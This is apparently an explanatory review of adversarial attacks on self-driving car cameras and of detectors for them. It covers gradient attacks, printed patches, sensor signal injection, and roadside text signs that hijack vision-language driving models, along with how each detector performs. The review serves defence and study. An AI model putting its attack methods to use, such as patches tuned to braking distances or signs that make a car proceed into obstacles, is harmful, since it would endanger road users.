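# Real-Time Detection of Adversarial Camera Images in Autonomous Driving

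## What the detector does and how its errors are counted

Self-driving cars use neural networks to interpret camera images. An adversarial image is one that someone has manipulated, digitally or physically, so that a neural network gives a wrong output. The network may miss a stop sign or report a car on an empty road. A detector is an extra component that runs alongside the driving system, the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. The detector labels each frame or short sequence of frames as normal or malicious. A malicious label raises an alarm so that the car can slow down or stop.

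Other sensors cannot fully replace cameras because, as Chen, Monteuuis and Petit point out in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, only a camera can read traffic signs, identify lane markings and see the colour of a traffic light. The other sensors on a car vary by maker. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar (laser ranging) on current Teslas, and 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars on Waymo's sixth-generation system.

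### From camera frame to driving command

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules. When a frame shows a pedestrian at a crossing, the perception module finds the pedestrian and estimates their position and speed. The prediction module forecasts where they will be over the next several seconds, the planning module computes a path that keeps clear of them, and the control layer converts that path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. If perception misses the pedestrian, the later modules work correctly but plan as if nobody were there. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri stress in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that there is little or no human oversight between modules, so a perception error can carry through to the brakes.

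An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data into driving actions as a single task. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, write this as a function, $y_t = A(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is all the sensor data at time $t$ (camera images, lidar, radar, satellite position, motion and speed readings) and $y_t$ is the steering, throttle and brake values. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, show that many current systems keep distinct intermediate stages, such as maps of occupied space. These systems still count as end-to-end because training adjusts every stage to improve the final driving plan.

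A detector can sit in three places:

- Before the network, where it examines the raw images. Sahu and colleagues' detector works this way. It takes the left, centre and right camera images from two successive time steps and needs no access to the driving system.
- On the network's internal signals, the values that its intermediate layers compute on the way to an answer.
- On the network's outputs. Chen and colleagues compare the boxes that an object detector (a network that finds cars or signs) draws around things with the outlines from a second network, and treat disagreement as a sign of attack.

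Sahu and colleagues object to methods that depend on bounding boxes, arguing that end-to-end systems do not supply them. According to Guan and colleagues, whether an end-to-end system supplies them depends on its design.

The detector's position also affects what an alarm means. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which tested monitors on runway images for aircraft landing, argues that an alarm from the raw input indicates only that the input is unusual. An alarm from internal signals can mean either that the input is unusual or that the network is misreading an ordinary one.

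### What makes an image adversarial

The formal definition starts from a genuine image $x$, stored as a long list of pixel values. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to it:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad F(x') \neq F(x)$$

$F$ is the network, and the last condition requires its output to change. For an object detector, that could mean losing a box or drawing one where there is no object. The double bars denote the size of $\delta$, and the perturbation bound $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. Under the most common measure, the $L_\infty$ norm, $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel value. Chen and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 16/255, so no value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 changes by more than 16.

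This definition fits digital attacks best. A patch (a printed or digital pattern confined to one region of the scene) changes few pixels but may change them completely. Signal injection, which disturbs the camera hardware with sound, light or electromagnetic waves, can visibly distort the whole frame. Sahu and colleagues include these cases by defining an attack more broadly, as any mapping from sensor inputs to sensor inputs that produces control commands that disrupt safe driving.

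A change of a few steps per pixel can flip an output because a network adds up contributions from a great many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, work this out for the simplest case, a unit that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results:

$$w^\top x' = w^\top x + w^\top \delta$$

The attacker raises each pixel value with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers each one with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. With $n$ pixel values and weights of average size $m$, the weighted sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. For example, with a million pixel values, an average weight size of 0.001, and $\epsilon = 0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the sum grows by 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10, although no pixel value changes by more than 1% of the scale. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally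 large, random changes typically shift the sum by about 0.01, which is a thousand times less. A network can therefore handle a grainy image correctly and still fail on one that looks clean to a person.

A real network has many layers, and the attacker cannot read the right direction straight off the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues use the gradient instead:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

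$J$ is the loss that training is meant to reduce, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and $y$ is the correct answer. The formula changes each pixel in the direction that increases the loss. On a standard set of small photographs, this one-step method raised a network's error rate to 87%.

Researchers still dispute whether the linear arithmetic is the real cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the main assumption behind this explanation and found that networks behave less linearly in the adversarial direction than in random ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) partly attributes adversarial images to networks representing more features than they have neurons, which makes the features interfere with one another. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026)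 measured the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a single class. For small images of 3,072 numbers, that set extended in about 3,060 dimensions, whereas natural images of one class vary along roughly 20. If they are right, almost any image has a close neighbour that the network would confidently classify as a cat. A detector can work without a settled theory, but it probably cannot rely on pixel distance, since the malicious image may be very close to the genuine one.

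The main alternative to detection is to harden the network itself, for example by adversarial training, which adds adversarial images with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate on their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the hardened network's average confidence was still 81.4% when it was wrong. Salvatore and colleagues judge that, after a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. A detector leaves the network unchanged and adds a warning. It does not supply the right answer, so the car still needs a safe way to respond to the warning.

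### Malicious images and merely unusual ones

Fog, glare and sensor faults also degrade camera images. They are common causes of out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data, whether or not anyone tampered with them. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) distinguish two kinds in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. In a covariate case, the whole image looks different but its contents are familiar, as in rain or overexposure. In a semantic case, something new appears in an otherwise familiar scene, such as an animal absent from the training data. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests driving models on simulated haze with about 500 metres of visibility, dense fog with about 100 metres, and sudden brightness changes like those at a tunnel entrance.

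An image is unusual only relative to a training set. Schmidt and colleagues note that fog stops being a corner case once developers add foggy images to the training data. Whether an image is adversarial depends on whether it was manipulated and how the manipulation affects the network. All four combinations of these properties occur: an unmanipulated clear frame, an unmanipulated foggy frame when the training data lacks fog, a manipulated frame that resembles the training data, and a manipulated frame that is plainly distorted.

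This is why a general test for unusual inputs makes a weak attack detector. Dario and colleagues class adversarial attacks among the errors that networks make on inputs resembling their training data. Sahu and colleagues found some evidence of the weakness when they applied kernel PCA, a statistical test for out-of-distribution inputs, to three attacks. Blurred images partly separated from clean ones, but images with digitally added ghost objects or electromagnetic interference did not. A classifier trained on examples of the three attacks told them apart on the same kind of raw frames, so the images did contain traces that the general test failed to pick out.

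The opposite error is to report bad weather as an attack. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) considers natural shifts more likely than attacks in real-world tests, so a detector will encounter fog far more often than attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.4% accuracy for one detector on small photographs with harmless random noise. The benchmark used for that test also contains fog, snow and motion blur, which matter more on a road.

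Attacks and poor visibility sometimes occur together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated stop sign with adversarial alterations under severe sun glare, for which the perception system gave no reliable output. Gupta and Passerone treat weather as a factor that can amplify or mask an attack, not as an attack itself.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

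Most detectors compute an anomaly score, which measures how far an input departs from what the detector treats as normal, and raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. Some researchers reverse the scale. Chen and colleagues, for example, compute a consistency score, where a low value is suspicious.

Suppose a detector scores fifteen frames, ten normal and five malicious:

- Normal: 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.62
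- Malicious: 0.35, 0.55, 0.70, 0.84, 0.91

With the threshold at 0.5, the results are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious frames (5) | 4 true positives | 1 false negative |
| Normal frames (10) | 1 false positive | 9 true negatives |

The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, here 4/5 or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags, here 1/10 or 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 catches all five malicious frames, but the false positive rate doubles to 20%. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarms but lets two malicious frames through.

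The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counted as half. The fifteen frames form 5 × 10 = 50 such pairs, and the malicious frame scores higher in 47 of them, so the AUC is 0.94. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold, but a car has to run with one threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee a tolerable false positive rate at that threshold.

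The true positive rate and false positive rate mean little on their own. One kernel PCA baseline in Sahu and colleagues' comparison had a true positive rate of 100% for electromagnetic interference, but it also detected interference in 75% of the images without it. Its AUC for that attack was only 0.625.

The error counts also depend on what counts as a positive. An attack detector should flag every malicious frame, whereas the safety measures that Dario and colleagues use count any frame on which the monitored network errs, whatever the cause, as a positive. Flagging a manipulated image that fails to fool the network is therefore correct for an attack detector but a false alarm under their measures.

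### Three demands on one component

A usable detector has to catch attacks, raise few false alarms in normal driving, and finish within the frame time. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. At 20 frames per second, even a false positive rate of 0.1% means 72 false alarms an hour. False alarms discard good perception output, a loss that runtime monitoring researchers call availability cost. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) found that some monitors rejected so much good output that the driving functions could not have used the perception component at all.

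The third constraint is time. In Sahu and colleagues' simulations, the driving system runs at 20 steps per second, which leaves 50 milliseconds per step. Checking only an occasional frame is risky, because attacks on as few as two frames per second were enough to cause dangerous driving. Their detector needs 0.16 milliseconds per input on a workstation graphics card. Other methods are much slower. *Provable Adversarial Detection* lists runtimes from 5 to 152 milliseconds for six detectors on very small photographs, and if those are times per image, four of the six would overrun a 50-millisecond step. A detector that works on the network's outputs also has to wait for the network to finish. The simulations did not enforce the 50-millisecond limit, because the simulator's clock stops until the driving system responds.

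## How manipulated camera images make a car drive unsafely

A neural network's wrong output affects a car's steering or brakes only if the error comes at the right moment and lasts long enough. Whether it does depends on how the attacker gets the manipulation into the image and how the rest of the driving system uses the output.

### The kinds of attack

Bounded digital attacks alter pixel values after the camera has recorded them, so the attacker needs access to the car's data, for example through compromised software. Sahu and colleagues tested a digital attack called SNAL (Steal Now, Attack Later), which adds faint traces of objects taken from a stock of other images. An object detector then reports many objects that are not there, even though every pixel stays close to its original value.

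An attacker can use a patch without access to the car, by printing a pattern and putting it on a sign, a vehicle, a T-shirt or an advertising panel. The patch can make the object detector miss something real, such as a stop sign (a hiding attack), or report a sign that does not exist (an appearing attack).

Patches tend to work best on the object detector they were designed against, which is rarely the one in a particular car. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tried to overcome this by designing one patch against two detectors at once. They then tested it on a third. They measured mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are right. On a standard photo collection, the third detector scored 56.89% with plain grey patches on the objects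 and 32.08% with the adversarial ones. The grey patches served as a control, since covering part of an object makes it harder to find anyway. Zhu and colleagues also printed the patch and filmed it indoors and outdoors, but they give no success rates for those tests.

In signal injection, sound can disturb the motion sensors that a camera uses to steady its image, so the stabiliser blurs the picture. Electromagnetic waves can corrupt the data between the image sensor and the processor, which leaves coloured strips across the frame. When a camera records an image row by row, pulsed light brightens some rows and misses others, so bands appear.

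Some attacks work without distorting the image. Several experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in text. Such a model can read a roadside sign and treat the words as an instruction. The sign may look ordinary, so a detector that searches for odd pixel patterns would probably miss it.

### Blur, ghost objects and interference in simulated traffic

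Sahu and colleagues tested acoustic blur, SNAL and electromagnetic interference in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The tests were closed-loop, meaning the car's actions changed what its cameras saw next. Two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, drove the same 1,130-metre town route in dense traffic. Both combine cameras with other sensors, but the researchers disturbed only the camera images. They assumed the attacker could not query the driving system or see its parameters.

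The test scores each run with three quantities:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{l_A}{l_R}, \qquad P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}, \qquad DS = R \times P$$

Route completion $R$ is the distance the car covered, $l_A$, as a percentage of the route length $l_R$. The infraction penalty $P$ starts at 1, and each of the $n_j$ infractions of type $j$ multiplies it by a factor $p_j$. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. The driving score $DS$ is $R \times P$. A car that finishes the route but hits two other vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

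That is what happened to Transfuser when the researchers blurred one frame in 11, or roughly two frames a second.

| Driving score under simulated acoustic blur | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 74.24 |
| One frame in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One frame in 4 | 18 | 26.13 |
| Every frame | 0.13 | 1.47 |

When every frame was blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. Interfuser spent 45% of its drive outside its lane and got stuck after 9% of the route. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally smaller performance losses to its safety controller, which applies safety constraints when the system chooses its control actions.

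The other two attacks had less regular effects. SNAL with a perturbation bound of 4 cut Transfuser's score to 23.4 when it altered every frame, but to 1.13 when it altered only one frame in four. Under the strongest continuous electromagnetic interference, Transfuser covered only about three metres of the route, so it scored 0.26 despite committing no infractions. A car that barely moves can therefore score about as low as one that hits eleven things, although the danger to other people is quite different. Comparisons between attacks need to include collisions as well as the score.

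Three of Interfuser's nine runs under electromagnetic interference scored a perfect 100, well above its 74.24 without any attack. In the unattacked run, Interfuser drove so cautiously, with needless stops, that it ran out of time. The interference may have prevented some of those stops. The higher scores could also be due to chance, because the simulator has some randomness and one slightly different control action changes the traffic around the car for the rest of the run. Sahu and colleagues report one score per setting on one route, so small differences between settings mean little. The collapse under continuous blur is more convincing because it is very large and both systems show it.

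### From a missed stop sign to a missed stop

Most research on stop-sign patches has counted the frames in which an object detector misses the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether those misses would make a car run the sign. They printed attacked signs from earlier research, filmed them beside a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured the detection rate in each of nine distance bands. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and deleted some of its detections of the sign to match the measured rates. After detection, the car had the usual tracking, planning and control stages. The tracker links detections across frames and keeps an object for a short time after it disappears.

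Five pairings of an attack with an object detector were tested at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each. The car never crossed the stop line, even though the most successful attack had an average success rate of 71.2% when tested on the object detector alone.

Distance explains most of the gap. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. In one pairing, the object detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker was already following the sign well before the car had to brake. The attacks worked better from far away, where the sign is only a few pixels wide and missing it does little harm.

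The 71.2% figure also overstates the patch's effect. It is an average over all nine distance bands, including the five beyond 20 metres, where that object detector never found the sign even without the patch. Those five bands still count as near-total success for the patch.

The researchers then built SysAdv, a method that tunes a patch to the distances at which missing the sign can still prevent the car from stopping in time. The violation rate rose from zero to between 10% and 100%, depending on the speed and the object detector, and averaged around 70%. The earlier attacks therefore failed partly because they weren't tuned to these distances, which an attacker who knows them can correct.

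In other tests in the same paper, older attacks did make the car drive unsafely. At 35 mph with gentle braking (3.4 metres per second squared), one of them caused violations in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and 50% with another. With harder braking (6.0 metres per second squared), it caused none under either setting. Pedestrians were easier to hide than stop signs. An older attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs on average, and the SysAdv version raised this to about 82%.

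This test may overstate the car's performance because the simulator deleted each detection at random, independently of the one before. If real misses come in long streaks, a tracker would lose the sign more often than the test suggests.

### Tests on production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), a largely overlapping team, tested the printed signs on real cars. They used four unnamed models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patches on public object detectors and hoped the effect would carry over to the cars.

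The researchers combined each of three published hiding attacks with each of two public object detectors, which gave six patches for each type of sign. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, including one car that recognised both. The researchers tested each of the resulting 30 combinations of car and patch three times, driving across an empty rooftop car park at 5 mph. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when patches made for one academic network were tested on another.

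A success here meant that the car failed to show the driver the sign. The study did not measure whether a car driving itself would have gone through the junction.

The researchers suggest that the cars' memory for signs explains many of the failures. They showed a normal sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed its position, which the researchers call spatial memorisation. To succeed despite this memory, a hiding attack has to work during every stretch of the approach in which the car could register the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to work only once.

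Suppose the approach contains $m$ such stretches, and the attack succeeds in stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$. Then

$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad \text{appearing} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

With five stretches, a hiding attack that succeeds 80% of the time in each one succeeds in all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. An appearing attack that succeeds only 20% of the time in each has a 67% chance of planting a false sign in the car's memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated the average success rates of three published hiding attacks this way. The rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the object detector. One attack method that can either hide or create a sign succeeded against unfamiliar object detectors 12.4% of the time when hiding one and 64.2% of the time when creating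 one.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six stop-sign patches and the car that two patches fooled had it. Differences between the cars' networks presumably matter too.

The low speed may also have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they are. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so a slow car has much more time to register the sign. If a car needs one second to register it and the attack succeeds 90% of the time in each second, the formula gives the attack about a 10% chance of hiding the sign for the full 50 metres at 5 mph and about a 62% chance at 25 mph. The researchers kept to 5 mph because that was the car park's speed limit.

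The car tests covered only hiding attacks, so the 28 failures provide no evidence about false signs, which are the easier attack according to the team's own formula. A detector designed mainly to catch hidden stop signs could guard against the less likely problem.

### Driving models that can read

In *CHAI* (Command Hijacking against embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied signs whose plain text misleads a vision-language model. The attacker knows the model's standing instructions and can see its answers, but not its internal workings. A program searches for words and colours that change the model's answer across a set of images, because the attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will capture.

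One of the researchers' targets was DriveLM, a driving system that takes six camera images and answers a series of questions about the scene before it chooses an action. In one scene, DriveLM stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that read "Proceed", but it went ahead when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the word.

The optimised signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.78% of cases when DriveLM ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and in 54.74% when it ran on InternVL, an open model. Results on images held back from the search were similar, at 81.92% and 51.25%. Without any sign, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 2.08% of the held-back images and InternVL in 33.08%, so the sign accounts for much less of InternVL's figure. Neither model had been trained specifically for driving, and Burbano and colleagues leave open how models with such training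 would respond.

The headline of The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* goes further than these experiments, none of which used a road car. The DriveLM figures count answers to still images. The physical test used a small robotic vehicle with a second one blocking its path. GPT-4o's output was to proceed in 4.28% of cases without a sign, 87.76% with a printed sign on the obstacle, and 92.50% with the sign beside it. The researchers calculated these rates from photographs taken by the robot's camera, so they are not collision rates. One answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended it because of the sign.

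Ignoring text would not be a good defence. Burbano and colleagues point out that cars already struggle with road workers who hold up signs, and a car that ignores unfamiliar text would handle them even worse. Attackers can also make the sign harder for bystanders to question by changing its language. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English all worked in the paper's examples.

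Patches without readable text can also fool vision-language models. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, put adversarial patterns on advertising space in CARLA and tested the driving models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one scenario, the patch was on a bus shelter, and a car approached a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian was on it. In the other, a car drove at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard was meant to make it turn right. The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with the patch, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it.

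The errors also persisted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive sampled frames, taken half a second apart, which is long enough to matter for braking. The patches were on advertising panels, not on the pedestrian or the barrier, so a detector that inspects only traffic signs and vehicles could miss them. As with the DriveLM results, the percentages measure recommendations, not crashes.

Such a model can also be attacked through inputs that a camera detector does not check. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted only the text commands that NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models receive, using scrambled words, odd capital letters and wrong characters. In closed-loop simulation, this pushed the car significantly further off course in up to 72% of runs.

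### What has happened on real vehicles

Printed signs have misled production cars in a few controlled tests. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system, using altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues list two later tests. A 2022 attack worked on one unidentified car model, but when they reproduced it, it failed on all four of their cars. A 2024 attack that creates false signs was tried on a single Tesla model. The tests so far cover individual functions on individual cars, so they give little reason to expect that one printed pattern would fool most cars.

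Burbano and colleagues tested their text signs on a small robotic vehicle. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested their patches with real signs but simulated driving. Fernandez and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, as did Sahu and colleagues, who processed images to imitate the effects of sound and electromagnetic waves. Their scores show how continuous blur would affect a driving system, but not how easily someone at the roadside could keep a moving car's camera blurred.

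These studies don't document any malicious attacks on public roads, but they weren't designed to look for them. They therefore don't show how often a detector in everyday use would encounter a real attack.

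## Classifiers trained on examples of attacks

The most direct way to build a detector is to collect normal and attacked images, label them, and train a network to tell them apart. This is called supervised detection. The network computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, such as "normal" or "blur attack", and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training usually minimises the average of $-\log p_k$ for the correct class $k$, which pushes the probability of that class towards 1. In the car, the trained network runs on every frame and can report the most probable class or use $1 - p_{\text{normal}}$ as an anomaly score. Suppose the scores are 2 for normal and 1, 0 and 0 for three kinds of attack. The probability of "normal" is then 61% and the anomaly score is 0.39. A detector that reports the most probable class raises no alarm, but one that compares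 the anomaly score with a threshold of 0.33 does.

Researchers generally have to make the attacked images themselves by running published attack programs on ordinary pictures, so what the detector learns depends on which programs they chose.

### The AD² detector

Sahu and colleagues trained their detector, AD², on the three attacks from their driving tests: acoustic blur, SNAL's ghost objects and electromagnetic interference. They recorded images while Transfuser drove in CARLA and took one sample per second. Each sample holds six images, from the left, centre and right cameras at two successive time steps 0.05 seconds apart. The detector processes them in four stages:

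1. A small ResNet, a common type of image network, reduces each image to a vector of 64 numbers.
2. A spatial transformer compares the three cameras' vectors. The cameras' views overlap, so neighbouring images should agree about the part of the scene they share.
3. A temporal transformer compares the two time steps. A car at 30 mph moves only about 67 centimetres between them, so most of the scene should look nearly the same.
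4. An output layer gives scores for four classes: normal, blur, ghost objects and interference.

A transformer is a network that relates the items in a set to one another through a calculation called attention. From each vector it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $u_i$, using weights learned in training. Its output for item $i$ is a weighted mixture of all the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i^\top k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

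Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of item $i$ matches the key of item $j$, so information from one camera can change how the network treats another. Each of AD²'s two transformers has one such layer, with four parallel sets of attention weights. Each also has an extra learned vector that summarizes the comparison for the next stage.

The training set had 11,210 samples. The test set had 4,450 samples, with 1,780 normal samples and 890 for each attack. Sahu and colleagues compared AD² with two versions of kernel PCA, a simple measure of sharpness, and an earlier detector called CyberDet.

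| | Accuracy | Normal samples labelled as attacks | Blur identified | Ghost objects identified | Interference identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA (CoRP version) | 40.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Kernel PCA (CoP version) | 40.2% | 99.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sharpness measure | 58.5% | 10.2% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| CyberDet | 98.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| AD² | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

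The 40% for kernel PCA is the same score a program would get by always answering "normal". The CoRP version was right only about the 890 blurred samples and the 890 with real interference, which together make up exactly 40% of the test.

The sharpness measure computes how much each pixel differs from its neighbours (a quantity called the Laplacian, $\Delta I$) and then how much that difference varies across a region $\Omega$:

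$$\phi = \sum_{(i,j) \in \Omega} \left( \Delta I_{ij} - \overline{\Delta I} \right)^2$$

Blur reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels, which lowers $\phi$, so the measure identified every blurred sample. Ghost objects and coloured strips don't make an image smoother, and the measure missed nearly all of them.

CyberDet, by Lucian Sasu and Sorin Grigorescu, also starts from differences within the image, but it repeats the subtraction several times and passes the result to a ResNet. Repeating the subtraction makes a small change on a smooth gradient easier to detect. For example, in a row of pixels with the values 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108, the differences between neighbours are all 2, and the differences between those differences are all 0. If an attacker raises the middle pixel by 4, the second set of differences becomes 4, −8 and 4.

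CyberDet's accuracy of 98.1% would still be far too low for a car that acted on every alarm. It labels 2.5% of normal frames as attacks, which at 20 frames per second means a false alarm every two seconds on average. The comparison may be slightly unfair to CyberDet, which was built to separate attacked images from genuine ones, not to identify the type of attack.

AD² is also smaller than CyberDet, with 1.1 million parameters compared with 23.5 million. On an NVIDIA Quadro RTX 5000 graphics card, AD² takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample and CyberDet takes 0.26. Both fit easily into a time step, so speed is hardly a reason to choose between them. The smaller size could matter more on a car's computer, which also has to run the driving system.

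### The limits of the perfect score

The same three attack programs produced both the training and test images. AD² may therefore have learned the traces these programs leave, such as the exact form of a simulated blur. Sound waves acting on a real camera's stabiliser could leave different traces. Sahu and colleagues used different routes for training and testing, so the detector could not simply memorise the scenery, but they used only one route for each.

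All the images came from the CARLA simulator. Sensor noise, dirt on the lens and motion blur affect images from real cameras, and AD² has no class for any of these. It has to assign a naturally blurred frame to one of its four classes, and "blur attack" is an obvious candidate. The test can't show how often AD² would mistake natural blur for an attack. Even in the simulator, zero errors on 1,780 normal samples doesn't rule out a small but troublesome false alarm rate.

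It is also unclear whether AD² really works by checking consistency. The samples include all four combinations of clean and attacked time steps, and the label depends only on the later one:

| Earlier step | Later step | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Normal |
| Clean | Attacked | Attack |
| Attacked | Clean | Normal |
| Attacked | Attacked | Attack |

The second and third rows both contain a sudden change between the steps, but they have opposite labels. In the fourth row, both steps are attacked, so there may be no sudden change. A detector that only looked for sudden changes could not score 100% on this test. AD² must also recognise what an attacked frame looks like. CyberDet reached 98.1% without any modules for comparing cameras or time steps, which suggests that most of the necessary information is visible in single images. Sahu and colleagues don't report results with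 either transformer removed, so it is unclear how much the comparisons contribute.

The researchers tested AD² on recorded samples and didn't connect it to the car in the closed-loop tests, so its accuracy doesn't show whether an alarm would have prevented any of the collisions in those runs.

Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) report a much weaker experiment in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*. They took two ResNets already trained to classify everyday photographs and trained only a new output layer. The attack results they report are all for the one-step gradient attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The smaller network had a validation accuracy (accuracy on images kept out of training) of 100% after the first pass through the training data, 70% after each of the next seven, and 100% again after the ninth and tenth. The larger one stayed at 70%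 except for a drop to 30% after the seventh pass. Jumps of this size suggest a very small validation set, so the smaller network's final score of 100% is misleading on its own.

### Networks that locate patches

AD² labels a whole sample, but a patch covers only part of the scene. If a detector locates the patch, software can mask the suspicious region before the object detector processes the image, and the car may still detect the pedestrian or sign.

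SAC (*Segment and Complete*, 2021) predicts which pixels belong to a patch and outputs a mask covering the suspicious area. The software then removes that area from the image.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, started from an ordinary object detector instead. They replaced its usual categories with a single one, "patch", and retrained it on images containing adversarial patches. NAPGuard outputs boxes around suspected patches.

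The researchers mainly wanted to detect naturalistic patches, which resemble ordinary pictures. Two older methods that look for unusual gradients or features had average precision of only 5.7% and 9.4% on a mixture of naturalistic and cruder patches. Average precision here measures how well a method finds patches, not objects, and a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one.

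Wu and colleagues assumed that the harmful part of a patch lies mostly in its fine detail. They noticed that the fine detail of a naturalistic patch resembles its surroundings more than that of a crude patch does. They therefore trained NAPGuard on sharpened copies of the images, in which patch and surroundings are more alike, as well as on the originals. With $G(x) = x - \nabla^2 x$ for the sharpened copy of image $x$, the training loss is

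$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_d(x) + \alpha\, L_d(G(x)) + \beta\, \| h(x) - h(G(x)) \|^2$$

$L_d$ is the object detector's usual loss, $h$ is the features it computes internally, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms. The last term penalises the network if its features change when the image is sharpened, which encourages it to rely on patterns present in both versions. When NAPGuard runs, a filter also blurs regions with a lot of coarse natural content so that the fine detail of a patch stands out more.

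NAPGuard's training and test images came from a dataset that the researchers assembled, with 9,266 images and 25 patches, 15 of them naturalistic. The dataset covers more attacks than AD²'s three, but NAPGuard still depends on having examples of attacks.

NutNet, introduced in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), instead uses a generative model (a network that can produce images) to find regions that don't fit the distribution of clean images. In principle, it can flag a patch even if its training data contained nothing similar. Its developers designed it for both hiding and appearing attacks because most earlier defences handled only hiding attacks.

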